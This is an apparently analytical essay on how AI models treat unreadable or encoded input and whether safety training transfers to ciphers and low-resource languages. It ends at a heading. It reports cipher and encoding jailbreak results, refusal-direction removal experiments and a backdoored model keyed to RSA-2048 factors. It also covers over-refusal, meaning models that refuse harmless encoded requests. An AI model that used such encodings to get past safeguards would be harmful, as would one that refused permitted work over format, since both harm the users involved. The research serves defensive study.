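Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, uses "model splintering" to describe one way that people's intentions can fail to cover a new situation. People define goals in terms of some picture of the world. *Value generalisation theory of change* gives the examples of making money, saving lives and increasing happiness. If people have to adopt a new picture with different features, the old goal may no longer be well defined. Armstrong illustrates this with a set of objects that are all either red cubes or blue eggs. People can sort these without deciding whether color or shape matters, but they have to decide once they need to sort a red egg.

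The phrase "what the user asked for" becomes ambiguous in a similar way. In an ordinary message, the characters spell a sentence that says what the user wants, so nobody has to choose which of the three counts as the request. In Base64, the characters encode the sentence instead of spelling it out. If the user has pasted someone else's text, the sentence may not express what the user wants at all. A random string consists of characters that spell no sentence and express no request.

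In the podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022), Armstrong places such cases on a continuum. A car painted a new color, which is obviously still a car, is at one end, and changes so extreme that it is "really not clear what to do" are at the other. A greeting in Base64 seems close to the repainted car, at least for a model that can decode it, while a random string is much further toward the extreme end.

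Armstrong also distinguishes cases where people have a preference they haven't expressed from cases where they have no settled preference. *Beyond the human training distribution* describes an AI chief executive whose plans involve teddy bears grown from human brain tissue, and Armstrong admits that he could end up approving of or opposing them. Asking people for more feedback works when they have an unexpressed preference, but may not be enough when they have no settled one. He suggests that an AI should become more cautious when reasonable ways of extending its goal conflict.

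One reader objected that a system can leave its training distribution without changing how it represents the world. For example, a classifier that has seen only black cats and white dogs may sort them by color and so mislabel a white cat, but its internals need not change in any way that would reveal the error. The reader also doubted that any measure of uncertainty would catch every bad case. Armstrong answered that detection is a matter of degree and would be only part of the process.

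Wei Dai, another writer on the Alignment Forum, doubts that human values are reliable in unfamiliar conditions. Machine learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be different. In a strange enough situation, people's value judgments might be essentially random. Dai is mainly worried about powerful AI systems that confront people with new technologies or with persuasive but wrong arguments. But the same doubt applies to the people who rate a model's replies, because someone who has to choose the better of two replies to a random string may have no good reason for the choice.

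Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, thought the analogy was weaker than it seems, because people can reason explicitly and should be able to notice when they face something strange. Dai replied that explicit reasoning can also be wrong, and that it isn't clear what people should do once they notice. Another commenter expected to be indifferent between two completely alien situations rather than rank them at random.

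Both replies are fairly convincing for unreadable text. People may not care which of two polite responses a model gives to a random string, but they do care whether an agent deletes their files after reading one. They can tell this by considering the consequences instead of the string, and they can judge a rule for unreadable input the same way.

### Treat the message as if it were in plain language

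The same-meaning rule can be written as a condition on responses. Let x be a message in plain language, E a reversible encoding, and A(s) the set of acceptable responses to an input s. Then the rule is:

A(E(x)) = A(x)

A model M follows the rule if its response to the encoded message, M(E(x)), is in A(x). The two responses don't have to be identical, since a model may word its reply differently each time it gets the same input.

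The argument for this rule is that people usually care about what a message means, not how someone wrote it. A parent who asks about a fever in Twi needs the same advice as one who asks in English. The rule also stops people from changing a model's standards by changing the format of a request, and it lets developers reuse what they have already decided about plain requests.

Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, define a narrower goal that covers only safety. If a model responds safely to one input, it should respond safely to every input with the same meaning, including translations, ciphers and text split over several messages. A model could meet this condition by refusing every request written in cipher, or by responding unsafely to both the plain and enciphered versions of a request. The full same-meaning rule excludes both behaviors,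 as long as A(x) contains no unsafe responses and no needless refusals.

Any such rule needs a test for whether two inputs have the same meaning. Broomfield and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no universal standard of semantic distance". They suggest either naming a specific transformation that reasonably preserves meaning, such as translation, or comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that tend to be similar for texts with similar meanings. They also require that the two inputs be equally harmful. This requirement makes experiments cleaner, but it means deciding in advance whether putting a request in code can make it more worrying.

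A random string is a hard case because it has no original message x, yet it can be decoded into many different messages. If an encoding can shift each letter by a different amount, then for any five-letter string, one set of shifts produces "hello" and another produces "sorry". The rule must therefore cover only encodings that the sender might plausibly have used.

Even simple encodings can be ambiguous. The word "frog" is also "cold" with each letter moved three places. A model can compare the possible readings of a string s with Bayes' rule:

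P(x, E | s) ∝ P(x) · P(E | x), for every pair with E(x) = s

Here P(x) is the chance that the sender wanted to say x, and P(E | x) is the chance that they would write it using E, which may be plain language. "Frog" almost always means frog, because few people write in cipher. But if two friends have been discussing the weather in a cipher that shifts each letter three places forward, "cold" is the better guess. When two readings remain likely, the model can look for a response that is acceptable under both.

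A person's decision to encode a request can also be evidence about their intent. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people who ask about a certain chemical intend harm, and that 20% of them encode the question, compared with 0.5% of everyone else. Then about 4% of the people who encode the question intend harm. That large increase from 0.1% might justify more care with a borderline question, but the other 96% still intend no harm.

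The evidence is much weaker when the sender didn't choose the format. Email software produces Base64 automatically, and a Twi speaker may write in Twi because it's their language. For some questions, such as what the capital of Ghana is, the sender's motives hardly matter because the answer could do little harm.

One way to keep the rule is to treat the choice of format as part of the context. A model would respond to E(x) as it would to x accompanied by a plain note saying that the sender had chosen to encode it. For most requests, the note would not change the response. This version doesn't assume that encoding can never matter, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give the note.

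### Say that the input is unclear and ask

Often only the sender knows what an unreadable message means, so the obvious response is to ask. Unlike the same-meaning rule, asking also works for random strings, and the model doesn't have to pretend to understand. But it's hard to know when a question is worth the trouble.

A small calculation illustrates this. Let p be the chance that the model has read the message correctly, b the benefit of a right answer, c the loss from acting on a wrong reading, and k the loss from asking. Assume that if the model asks, the sender replies and the model's answer then yields the full benefit b.

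- Answering now is worth pb − (1 − p)c on average.
- Asking first is worth b − k.

Answering is better than asking when (1 − p)(b + c) < k, or equivalently when p > 1 − k/(b + c). Take b = 1 and k = 0.2. If a wrong reading does as much harm as a right answer does good, so that c = 1, the model should answer when it is more than 90% sure. If c = 99, it needs to be more than 99.8% sure. A model that is 95% sure should answer a trivia question in Base64 but ask before it acts on an encoded instruction to delete records.

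If nobody is there to reply, the alternative to acting is to do nothing, which can be given a value of zero. Acting is then better when p > c/(b + c), so the thresholds fall to 50% for c = 1 and 99% for c = 99. An agent working overnight should therefore go ahead with some low-stakes tasks that it would have asked about during the day. But if the garbled message might be an alarm, doing nothing could also cause harm.

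Asking can also be tiresome. An agent that reads a log with 3,000 random identifiers shouldn't send its user 3,000 questions. The total k would be large, and b would be close to zero because no one meant the identifiers to inform the agent.

The hardest case is a model that misunderstands a task without detecting the error. Running the model several times and checking whether its answers disagree can miss this. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) gave models programming tasks with incomplete descriptions and collected ten programs for each task. On one benchmark, MBPP, the ten programs behaved indistinguishably for between 50.3% and 73.0% of the incomplete tasks, depending on the model and the version of the benchmark. In those cases, the model followed the same interpretation each time, so comparing the programs gave no sign that it needed to ask a question.

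Those tasks were in ordinary language, so the percentages may be quite different for ciphers. A model that makes the same decoding error every time would also look just as consistent as one that decodes correctly. This matters most when wrong answers carry a large penalty. In the example with c = 99, suppose the model assigns 99.9% probability to its answer but is right only 95% of the time. It will answer, and its average score will be 0.95 − 0.05 × 99 = −4, whereas asking would have scored 0.8.

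Average performance is also a poor guide when a mistake can't be repaired. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) studies an agent that can ask a mentor a limited number of questions. The paper treats each round's payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and multiplies the payoffs instead of adding them. An agent with a 99.8% chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round has only about a 13.5% chance of getting through a thousand independent rounds. The approach assumes that the agent can transfer what it learns between similar inputs, but with unreadable text it may be unclear which inputs are similar, because two encoded strings can look almost the same and mean opposite things.

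### Refuse whatever cannot be read

A developer could avoid most of these judgments by having the model refuse unreadable input. This rule is simple and fairly easy to check, and it would rarely inconvenience anyone who types ordinary sentences. It would also help people supervise the model, because they could read every request it acted on.

Whether it is reasonable for a model to refuse unreadable input depends on who has to be able to read it. If people must be able to read it at sight, the model would have to refuse Base64, compiled code and DNA sequences, even when a user has a good reason to send them. If only the model must be able to read it, the model could still act on requests that its supervisors can't follow. A developer could have the model record a plain-language version of anything it decodes, but people would then depend on the model to decode it correctly.

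Languages that a model only partly understands are the hardest case. A model that partly understands Twi might refuse to answer the parent with the feverish child, and the parent would perhaps not know why. English speakers would almost never have this problem. Refusing is not necessarily the cautious choice, since the parent may need help quickly.

A more limited rule would let the model reply but not take important actions based on something it can't read. The model could tell the parent which parts of the question it understood and give general advice that would be safe under any likely reading. It could also answer a clear English question followed by forty random symbols. This rule is quite similar to asking, with refusal left for cases where the model has no safe way to help.

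### Treat it as data

Programmers often try to keep data separate from instructions. A photo editor, for instance, should display a picture of the words "delete all files" without deleting anything. A model could likewise copy, count, store or try to decode unreadable text without following any instructions in it.

If a string r has no recoverable message, the model should do roughly what it would have done without the string, apart from mentioning it if that would be useful. In notation, M(h + r) ≈ M(h), where M is the model and h is the rest of the conversation. This rule works well for the identifiers in a log, which an agent can copy into a report without treating them as instructions. It is also a sensible goal for optimized strings, if a model can meet it.

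The rule works poorly when a user deliberately writes an instruction in code. If someone asks for a bread recipe in a letter-shift cipher and the model replies only that the text contains a request for a bread recipe, it has understood the request but hasn't helped. This could also happen to someone who writes in a low-resource language, which would be much worse because they may have no other way to ask.

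The usual answer is that a message's authority should depend on who sent it, not on how it looks, which is roughly the Model Spec's view of tool outputs and quoted text. The model would then treat a user's request for a recipe the same way in cipher as in English. This solves most of the problem, but the model still has to determine whether the user wrote the encoded text or only pasted it.

Treating text as data rather than instructions doesn't make the data correct. An agent can ignore any instructions in a damaged dosage table and still copy a wrong number from it.

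### Forbid only the worst responses

It may be easier to agree on what a model must never do than on the best response to every string. Let F(s) be the set of forbidden responses to an input s. For every s, the model's response M(s) must not be in F(s), and any other response is allowed. The model could respond to a random string with a question, a joke or a poem, but it must not wipe a company's database.

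Paul Christiano developed a version of this idea in *Learning with catastrophes* (2016). He defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people would not accept it happening even once. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. He proposes that developers train a system to perform well in general and also make sure it never makes a catastrophic decision.

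In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), Evan Hubinger adopts two conditions from Christiano for defining "acceptable" behavior. The first is that people can be happy with a model that always behaves acceptably and performs well on average. The second is that requiring acceptable behavior shouldn't make a hard problem much harder. Honest mistakes and failing to do anything interesting both count as acceptable. This makes the standard attractive for unreadable input, since doing nothing is usually an option for a model that can't make sense of a string.

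The standard is also very low. A model that answered every question in Twi with "I don't know" would meet it. Christiano and Hubinger intend it to work alongside training for good average performance, but a language with few users may barely affect the average, so a developer who cares about those users needs a further rule.

It is also unclear which inputs the standard should cover. Under *Learning with catastrophes*, a failure counts only if the agent's observations were plausible ones that people have a right to expect it to handle. This could be read to exclude a string of forty random symbols, which would be dangerous because anyone can type such a string and an attacker can search for one that causes harm. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* avoids this gap by defining an input as catastrophic if it would lead to catastrophic behavior, whatever the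 input looks like.

One reader of Christiano's post questioned whether any policy could always avoid catastrophe. An environment could produce a terrible outcome whatever the agent did, so a judge that looks only at outcomes could fail any policy. The judge could instead ask whether the agent's action would knowably cause something bad. That seems a fairer test for unreadable input too. By that test, a model that replies "I can't read this" has not made a catastrophic decision, even if the message was a warning about a fire.

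A related difficulty is that F(s) can depend on what s means. Deleting a database because of a random string is bad under almost any interpretation of the string. But the reply "yes" is harmless if an encoded message asks whether Accra is in Ghana, and possibly deadly if it asks whether two medicines are safe together. A model that can't read the message can avoid the first kind of harm by following general limits on its actions, but to avoid the second kind it has to say that it doesn't understand.

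Critics also doubt that developers can achieve such a guarantee. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organization FAR.AI, warns that worst-case robustness may continue to lag behind average ability, noting that even superhuman game-playing systems like AlphaZero were highly vulnerable to adversarial attack.

In an extreme example that Hubinger discusses, a deceptive model could behave well until it saw the factors of RSA-2048 and then misbehave. RSA-2048 is a very large product of two primes, and no one had published its factors when he wrote. Testers couldn't produce the input that would expose the model, because they would have to factor the number first. Christiano proposed that testers search for descriptions of inputs, called pseudo-inputs, instead of the inputs themselves, and Hubinger formalizes and explores this remedy. One such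 description is "any input that contains the factors". The model would then have to be acceptable on every input that fits the description.

Random failures are difficult to rule out as well. Suppose a model has behaved acceptably on n test inputs, and every failure rate between 0 and 1 seemed equally likely before the tests. The chance of at least one failure on the next m inputs is then m/(n + m + 1). After a million successful tests, that is about 1% for the next 10,000 inputs and about 50% for the next million. This calculation relies on the new inputs being like the test inputs, which is a poor assumption for strange text.

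The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is less worried than some about what powerful models will do on unfamiliar inputs. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he takes seriously the concern that a model's alien drives could lead to catastrophe on such inputs, but he thinks developers don't need to build systems with the long-term goals that make this most dangerous, especially at intermediate levels of ability. His *Giving AIs safe motivations* starts with getting a model to follow instructions on safe inputs and then considers whether this will generalize. If Carlsmith is right, a strange reply to a random string is more likely to be a local mistake than the start of a harmful plan, though a local mistake can still do serious damage if the model controls something important.

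### Which rules fit together?

The rules often call for different responses to the same input. In this table, "refuse" means refusing any input that people can't read or that the model doesn't fully understand.

| Input | Same meaning | Ask when unsure | Refuse | Treat as data | Forbid the worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user's trivia question in Base64 | Answer it | Answer if the reading is likely | Refuse | Report what it says | Any harmless reply |
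| A user's encoded command to delete files | Treat it as a plain command | Ask first | Refuse | Don't carry it out | Don't cause irreparable loss |
| A medical question in Twi, partly understood | Give the advice an English speaker would get | Check the uncertain part | Refuse | Translate or describe it | Avoid dangerous advice |
| A random string alone in a chat | No guidance | Ask what the user meant | Refuse | Don't act on it | Any harmless reply |
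| A random identifier in a log | No guidance | Ask, though it's usually pointless | Stop work | Copy or store it | Any harmless action |

Forbidding the worst responses can be combined with any of the other approaches, because it only sets an outer limit. Within that limit, it is reasonable for the model to start with the source of the text. It should treat anything from a web page or a log as data. If the text comes from a user and the model can probably read it, the model should treat it like a plain message, but require more certainty as the stakes rise. If it can't read the text well enough, it should say so and ask what the user meant. It should mostly reserve refusal for requests it would also refuse in plain language.

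This approach favors the same-meaning rule over refusal for the Base64 question. A developer might still choose refusal for a system that controls dangerous equipment, where it could matter more that people can read every command than that the system accepts every format. For a general chat assistant, the drawbacks of refusal would probably far outweigh the benefits.

The conflict is harder to resolve for the encoded command to delete files. Under the same-meaning rule, the model should obey if it would obey the plain command, but if it treats the text as data, it shouldn't. The model can satisfy both concerns by showing the user the decoded command and asking one question, whether to run it. When the user is away, the model has to choose, and leaving the files alone is usually better because someone can delete them later. The choice is harder if the files contain private information that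 is about to become public, because waiting could then do permanent harm too.

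## Does safety training carry over to ciphers and encodings?

Safety training carries over only partly to encoded text. Some models answer requests in cipher that they would refuse in plain English, while others refuse nearly everything in an unfamiliar format, including harmless questions. A model may also misread a message and write about something else, which some scoring methods count as safe and others as unsafe. Early studies mostly counted how often models complied with harmful requests. Later work that measures separately whether models understand the text and whether they refuse is a better guide to how well safety training carries over.

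### Early measurements

Wei and colleagues proposed mismatched generalization in 2023, when GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 were among the strongest models. They argued that such models could read Base64 but had never been trained to refuse requests written in it. If they were right, these models should comply with harmful requests more often in Base64 than in plain English, and a model too weak to read Base64 should rarely comply with the Base64 versions.

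"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" reports tests on 32 harmful requests adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing, with every reply labeled by hand. In plain English, GPT-4 complied with one request and Claude v1.3 with none. When both the request and the reply were in Base64, GPT-4 complied with 11, Claude with 12, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller OpenAI model, with one. But GPT-3.5 Turbo refused only two. Its other 29 replies were labeled unclear, meaning it hadn't understood the request or had gone off topic.

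These results fit the explanation, but they depend a good deal on the format of the reply. When only the request was in Base64, GPT-4 complied with three of the 32 and Claude with none, which is hardly different from plain English. With another Base64 variant, GPT-4 complied with five and Claude with one. Mismatched generalization could still explain this, since the alignment data presumably contained no refusals written in Base64 either. But these results are weak evidence that encoding a request is enough to get around safety training.

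In a larger comparison, *GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) tested requests in 11 areas, including crime, insults and privacy. When the requests were in ASCII, which writes each English character as a number, GPT-4 gave unsafe replies 72.1% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo 23.7%. Neither model gave any unsafe replies to the plain versions of the crime requests. The researchers concluded that "the more powerful the model, the unsafer the response with ciphers".

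Yuan and colleagues also invented ciphers that randomly replaced each letter of the alphabet with another. These didn't work even after more than ten examples, which suggested that models could read only the letter ciphers they had seen in pretraining. But *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that some models can converse in an invented letter cipher and still refuse harmful requests in it.

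### Decoding and complying

A model has to decode a harmful request before it can comply with it, so the harmful compliance rate is the product of two quantities:

harmful compliance rate = P(decodes) × P(complies | decodes)

This assumes that a model never gives a harmful answer to a request it hasn't decoded, which should be nearly true.

Suppose one model decodes 10% of the harmful requests in some cipher and complies with 80% of those. Its harmful compliance rate is 8%. A second model decodes 95% and complies with 20% of those, for a rate of 19%. The second model's rate is higher, but its safety training transfers much better, because it complies with only a fifth of the requests it can read. If the first model learned to decode 95% of requests and didn't otherwise change, its rate would rise to 76%.

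The total still matters to a developer deciding whether to release a model, because it measures how often people would get harmful answers. But it is a poor measure of whether safety training has carried over, and it can change quickly when a model learns to read a new cipher.

In tests by Wei and colleagues, GPT-4 complied with five of the 32 requests (16%) in ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places, compared with 34% in Base64. But it refused only seven of the ROT13 requests, and its other 20 replies were unclear. It complied with 42% of the 12 requests it seems to have understood, so ROT13 looked safer mainly because GPT-4 was bad at reading it.

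### Are more capable models less safe on ciphers?

More capable models generally decode more encoded requests. The claim that they are less safe would be more worrying if they also complied with a larger share of the requests they decoded.

Yuan and colleagues report enough data for a rough check of this on the crime requests. People judged whether each of 50 replies per condition was natural and relevant to the request. Dividing the share of unsafe replies by the share of relevant ones estimates how often each model complied once it had understood the request.

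| Encoding | Model | Relevant replies | Unsafe replies | Unsafe ÷ relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English in ASCII | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 48% | 37.2% | 78% |
| English in ASCII | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.3% | 68% |
| Chinese in UTF | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 39.2% | 75% |
| Chinese in UTF | GPT-4 | 98% | 46.2% | 47% |
| Chinese in Unicode | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72% | 26.6% | 37% |
| Chinese in Unicode | GPT-4 | 98% | 10.7% | 11% |

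By this estimate, GPT-4 was no less safe than the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo in any of the three encodings, and it was probably safer in the two Chinese ones. The ASCII difference is too small to mean much. With only 50 replies, the true share of relevant replies for GPT-3.5 Turbo could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 62%.

The averages over all 11 areas are harder to explain this way, because GPT-4's 72.1% is about three times GPT-3.5 Turbo's 23.7%. If GPT-4 understood twice as many requests in every area, as it did for crime, that would account for a factor of two. The rest of the difference may be because GPT-4 complied more often with the requests it understood, or because GPT-3.5 Turbo had more trouble reading the other kinds of request. The researchers judged relevance only for crime, so we can't tell from their data.

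The examples of unsafe replies in the researchers' setup also contributed to the 72.1%. When they replaced these with harmless examples, GPT-4's rate of unsafe replies to the crime requests in ASCII fell from 68.3% to 2.0%. The rate was 1.0% with harmless examples and all the text in ordinary English, so ASCII itself made almost no difference. But even with harmless examples, GPT-4 gave unsafe replies to 25.6% of requests in a letter-shift cipher and 39.7% in Morse code. These two figures are probably the best evidence from 2023 that GPT-4's safety training failed to cover ciphers it could read.

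Anthropic's Claude 2, also a capable model, did not have this problem. It gave relevant replies to 96% of the ASCII requests and unsafe replies to none, despite the unsafe examples.

Broomfield and colleagues later tested three sizes of Claude 3 on requests that used ciphers. When each request came in a single message, the smallest model, Haiku, gave harmful answers 40% of the time, Sonnet 26%, and the largest, Opus, 10%. The scoring doesn't distinguish refusing from failing to decode, but Opus was probably not the worst of the three at decoding. When the researchers spread the same requests over several messages, the rates were 27% for Haiku, 40% for Sonnet and 21% for Opus. Opus still had the lowest rate, but the rate no longer fell with each increase in size.

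The comparison between one message and several was part of a broader test of whether models respond equally safely to inputs with the same meaning. Averaged over all the models, attacks succeeded at similar rates in the two formats, 21.0% for one message and 24.1% for several, but individual requests showed large differences. Of the attacks that worked on Opus, 41.7% worked only over several messages and 8.3% only as a single message, so the outcome depended on the format in half of these cases, although the content was the same.

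Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would not fix mismatched generalization and could make it worse, because models would keep gaining abilities that safety training didn't cover. Models did learn to read more ciphers and encodings, as they predicted, but there is little evidence that models that read encoded text better comply more often with the requests in it, and several results suggest the opposite. A more capable model is still riskier if its safety training doesn't improve, since it can carry out more of the requests it should refuse.

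### Measuring decoding directly

A relevant reply is only a rough sign that a model has decoded the text. A more direct test is to give the model an encrypted text and ask only for the original. In *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) ran this test on five models from 2024, using harmless and harmful texts and nine kinds of encryption.

On harmless texts in a letter-shift cipher, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recovered the exact original 99% of the time, GPT-4o 90%, GPT-4o mini 58%, Mistral Large 8% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 4%. A low harmful compliance rate on this cipher would therefore not be evidence that safety training carried over in the last two models. None of the five did well on less common ciphers. Even Claude recovered only 1% of texts in Bacon's cipher, which is simple but rare and makes a short text about eight times as long in tokens.

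The models often decoded harmful texts less accurately or declined to try. In the letter-shift cipher, Claude exactly decoded 99% of harmless texts but 64% of harmful instructions. Maskey and colleagues count such drops as over-refusal, since the models only had to decode the instructions, not follow them. OpenAI's Model Spec probably supports this view in most cases, because it lets assistants transform text that users supply.

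Refusal may not explain every drop, though. In the letter-shift cipher, the average character-level similarity between Claude's output and the original fell from 1.00 to 0.70, as it would if Claude often replied with something else. In Atbash, a cipher that reverses the alphabet, Claude's exact matches fell by a similar amount, from 90% to 58%, but the similarity fell only from 0.99 to 0.92. Claude apparently still decoded most of those texts but made small mistakes or changed a word or two. GPT-4o's exact-match rate for Morse code was 86% for both harmless texts and harmful instructions.

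### Refusing harmless messages

A model can score well on encoded attacks by refusing every encoded request. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked for this by sending harmless requests through the same encoding as harmful ones. The study tested four small open models and replaced letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, which people could still read easily. The models could decode between 88% and 98% of the text.

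The table shows the share of requests that each model refused, out of 100 of each kind.

| Model | Plain, harmful | Plain, harmless | Encoded, harmful | Encoded, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

On encoded text, Llama refused harmless and harmful requests equally often, so its refusals show no sign that it could tell them apart. Qwen's refusals do show such a sign, even though its score on the harmful requests was slightly lower. A test with only harmful requests would not reveal this difference, because all four models would get similar, very good scores. The encoding would even appear to make Mistral safer.

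To find the cause, the researchers kept the text that announced an encoded message but left the request in ordinary letters. Llama still refused 83% of the harmless requests, so it was mostly reacting to the announcement. Qwen refused 12%, about the same as with no announcement, so the unusual characters caused its extra refusals.

The results also depend on the encoding. In a bold mathematical alphabet, Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones. Mistral couldn't read this alphabet and refused every request. This is a problem for any method that counts a refusal as proof that the model understood the request, including the rough calculation for ROT13 above.

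By the same-meaning rule, refusing a harmless question because of its format is as much a failure as answering a harmful one. When Broomfield and colleagues encoded harmless requests in images or split them across several images, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 69% of them. They suspect that ciphers are more common in safety training than in pretraining, so models learn to associate them with danger. In 2023, Wei and colleagues had suspected that ciphers were more common in pretraining than in safety training. Neither group had access to the training data of the commercial models it tested, and both could have been right about the models of their time.

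### Misreading a message the model can decode

The formula above treats decoding as a single ability, but a model that can decode a message when asked may not do so when it simply replies to it. Bin Safi (2026), in *Recoverable but Unused*, tested this on ten open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The test requests included English rewritten in Leetspeak, which swaps some letters for digits, and Hindi rewritten in ITRANS, a fixed rule for writing it in Latin characters.

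On average, the models refused 98% of harmful requests in English and 48% of the same requests in Leetspeak. This drop overstates the loss of safety, because 52% of the Leetspeak replies were off topic and only 0.4% were on-topic answers. In ITRANS, 32% of replies were refusals, 9% were on topic and 58% were off topic. Very few of the on-topic answers were harmful. No model gave specific, usable harmful content in more than 4.5% of its replies to any type of rewriting.

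Qwen3-4B could evidently work out the meaning of requests written in ITRANS, but it didn't use that meaning in most replies. To test whether the models' behavior came from being unable to read the requests, Bin Safi showed them a rewritten request with four possible meanings and measured which one they ranked most likely. The models didn't have to answer the request, so a refusal couldn't affect the result. Qwen3-4B picked the right meaning for ITRANS requests 96.5% of the time, against 25% for guessing. In ordinary replies, it answered or refused only 16% of the same kind of request.

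The first term in the formula should therefore be the chance that a model decodes a message while replying. Most of Qwen's replies neither complied nor refused, but using its 96.5% instead would make its safety training appear to have transferred almost perfectly. At most 4.5% of its replies contained harmful content, so it would seem to comply with less than 5% of the harmful requests it understood.

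Understanding a message also didn't guarantee a refusal. The models refused 18% of the requests whose meaning they had identified and 8% of the others. They refused far more often when they had to write out the decoded request and then answer their decoded version. With ITRANS, Gemma-3-4B, an open Google model, went from refusing 34% of requests to refusing 86%, compared with 100% for the original Hindi. Refusals rose in 11 of 15 combinations of model and rewriting, and the gains tended to be larger where the decoding was more accurate. So the models still had their safety training, and training them to reason about the decoded request might make better use of it.

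The tests included Arabizi, an informal way of writing Arabic with Latin letters and digits. In this small sample of ten models, those that read Arabizi better, as measured by how often they engaged with harmless requests, also refused more harmful ones, with a correlation of 0.96. The largest model, Gemma-3-27B, refused 74% of harmful Arabizi requests, more than any other. It also gave specific harmful content most often, in 4% of its replies, perhaps because it understood more of what it read.

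When a model refuses a rewritten request, it may not use the same internal process as for ordinary text. Researchers can often find a "refusal direction" in a model's internal activations, whose strength governs whether the model refuses, and test which refusals disappear when they remove it. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the direction for ordinary Arabic turned all 17 tested refusals in Arabizi into compliance, but removing the direction for ordinary English did this to only 12 of 41 refusals in Leetspeak. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing the English direction changed 22% to 30% of English refusals but none of the 46 in Leetspeak. Removing a random direction had no effect in any of these tests. The remaining refusals must depend on something else, which a developer who checks only the ordinary refusal direction could miss.

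### Has the gap narrowed?

Some models released in 2024 still often complied with harmful requests written in ciphers. In tests with made-up language games, which rewrite text according to custom rules, 83% of harmful requests succeeded on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 89% on GPT-4o mini and 93% on GPT-4o. The small difference between the two OpenAI models could easily come from GPT-4o being better at decoding the text.

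Evidence on newer frontier models is less specific. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) found that attacks almost never succeeded against the Claude models it tested, while some other companies' models became much less safe under attack. This suggests that at least one developer has made a lot of progress, and it would be surprising if none of it applied to ciphers. But the result covers many kinds of attack, and it doesn't show whether a model given a cipher recognized the harm, failed to read the message, or refused because the text looked strange. Bin Safi and Zhang and colleagues can distinguish some of these cases, but they tested only open models, all far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

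It is also unclear how much training on one encoding helps with others. When researchers trained Llama-3.1-70B to refuse harmful requests in a set of language games, it still failed to recognize harmful content in other games. Adding Base64 and a few popular ciphers to the safety data might therefore fix the model's behavior in those formats but have little effect in others.

More general training can help, though. Zhang and colleagues studied Tülu 3, whose developers published its training recipe and saved versions from each stage. The researchers measured how much more often the model refused harmful requests than harmless ones. Between the first and last stages of training after pretraining, this difference grew from 55 to 80 percentage points for plain text. For text with lookalike letters, it grew from 20 to 46 points, mostly because the model refused fewer harmless requests. Text with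 lookalike letters therefore improved about as much as plain text, but it was still 34 points behind at the end, compared with about 35 at the start.

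## Does safety training carry over to low-resource languages and unusual scripts?

Safety training carries over only partly to low-resource languages, and how much depends on the language and the model. In one large 2026 comparison, three open models refused 88% of harmful requests in languages with plenty of text online and 44% in languages with little, though one of the three refused 86% of them in Swahili. The models also refused more harmless requests in the low-resource languages.

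Speakers of low-resource languages have a stronger claim to equal treatment than people who write in cipher. A question in Yoruba is natural text, even though it is unlike most of the data developers trained on. Choice of language is rarely evidence of bad intent, so the same-meaning rule needs almost no exceptions here.

A model can treat users equally across languages without giving them identical answers. A good answer in Twi about a child's fever might mention clinics in Ghana, and the model may need local knowledge to recognize a threat or a dangerous home remedy.

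### The gap since 2023

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English requests into other languages and sent them to GPT-4. According to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), the attack succeeded 79% of the time with low-resource languages and less than 15% of the time with high-resource ones. In a study first released in 2023, Deng and colleagues found that harmful content was about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

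Lemofouet and colleagues reviewed 50 studies, chosen from about 1,500, and concluded that the gap persists. They don't combine the results into an overall rate, so the review can't show whether the gap has shrunk. Most of the studies they cover trace the gap to pretraining, because alignment methods mainly improve safety in languages that a model already handles well. One study also found that training an aligned model on a new language can weaken its refusals even when all the new training data are harmless. A community that adapts an open model to its own language could therefore accidentally make the model less safe.

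Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on harmful requests in English and four West African languages. The model refused about 90% of the requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, which has about 2 million speakers. Faruna defines the loss as the relative drop in refusal rate from English, 1 − R_L/R_EN, where R_L and R_EN are the refusal rates in the other language and in English. For Igala this is 1 − 35/90, or 0.61. *LSR* lists 0.55, which is the difference between the two rates and understates the loss as defined.

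Some of the drop may come from the design of the test. The English requests were blunt, while the others presented the same aim as something like historical research or folklore. Faruna's program looked for English refusal phrases and also counted very short replies as refusals, so it could mistake a longer refusal in Yoruba for compliance. With only 14 requests per language, a model that refuses 5 could plausibly have a true refusal rate from 16% to 61%. The drop from English is probably real, but the ranking of the four West African languages by refusal rate is uncertain.

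### Refusals of harmful and harmless requests

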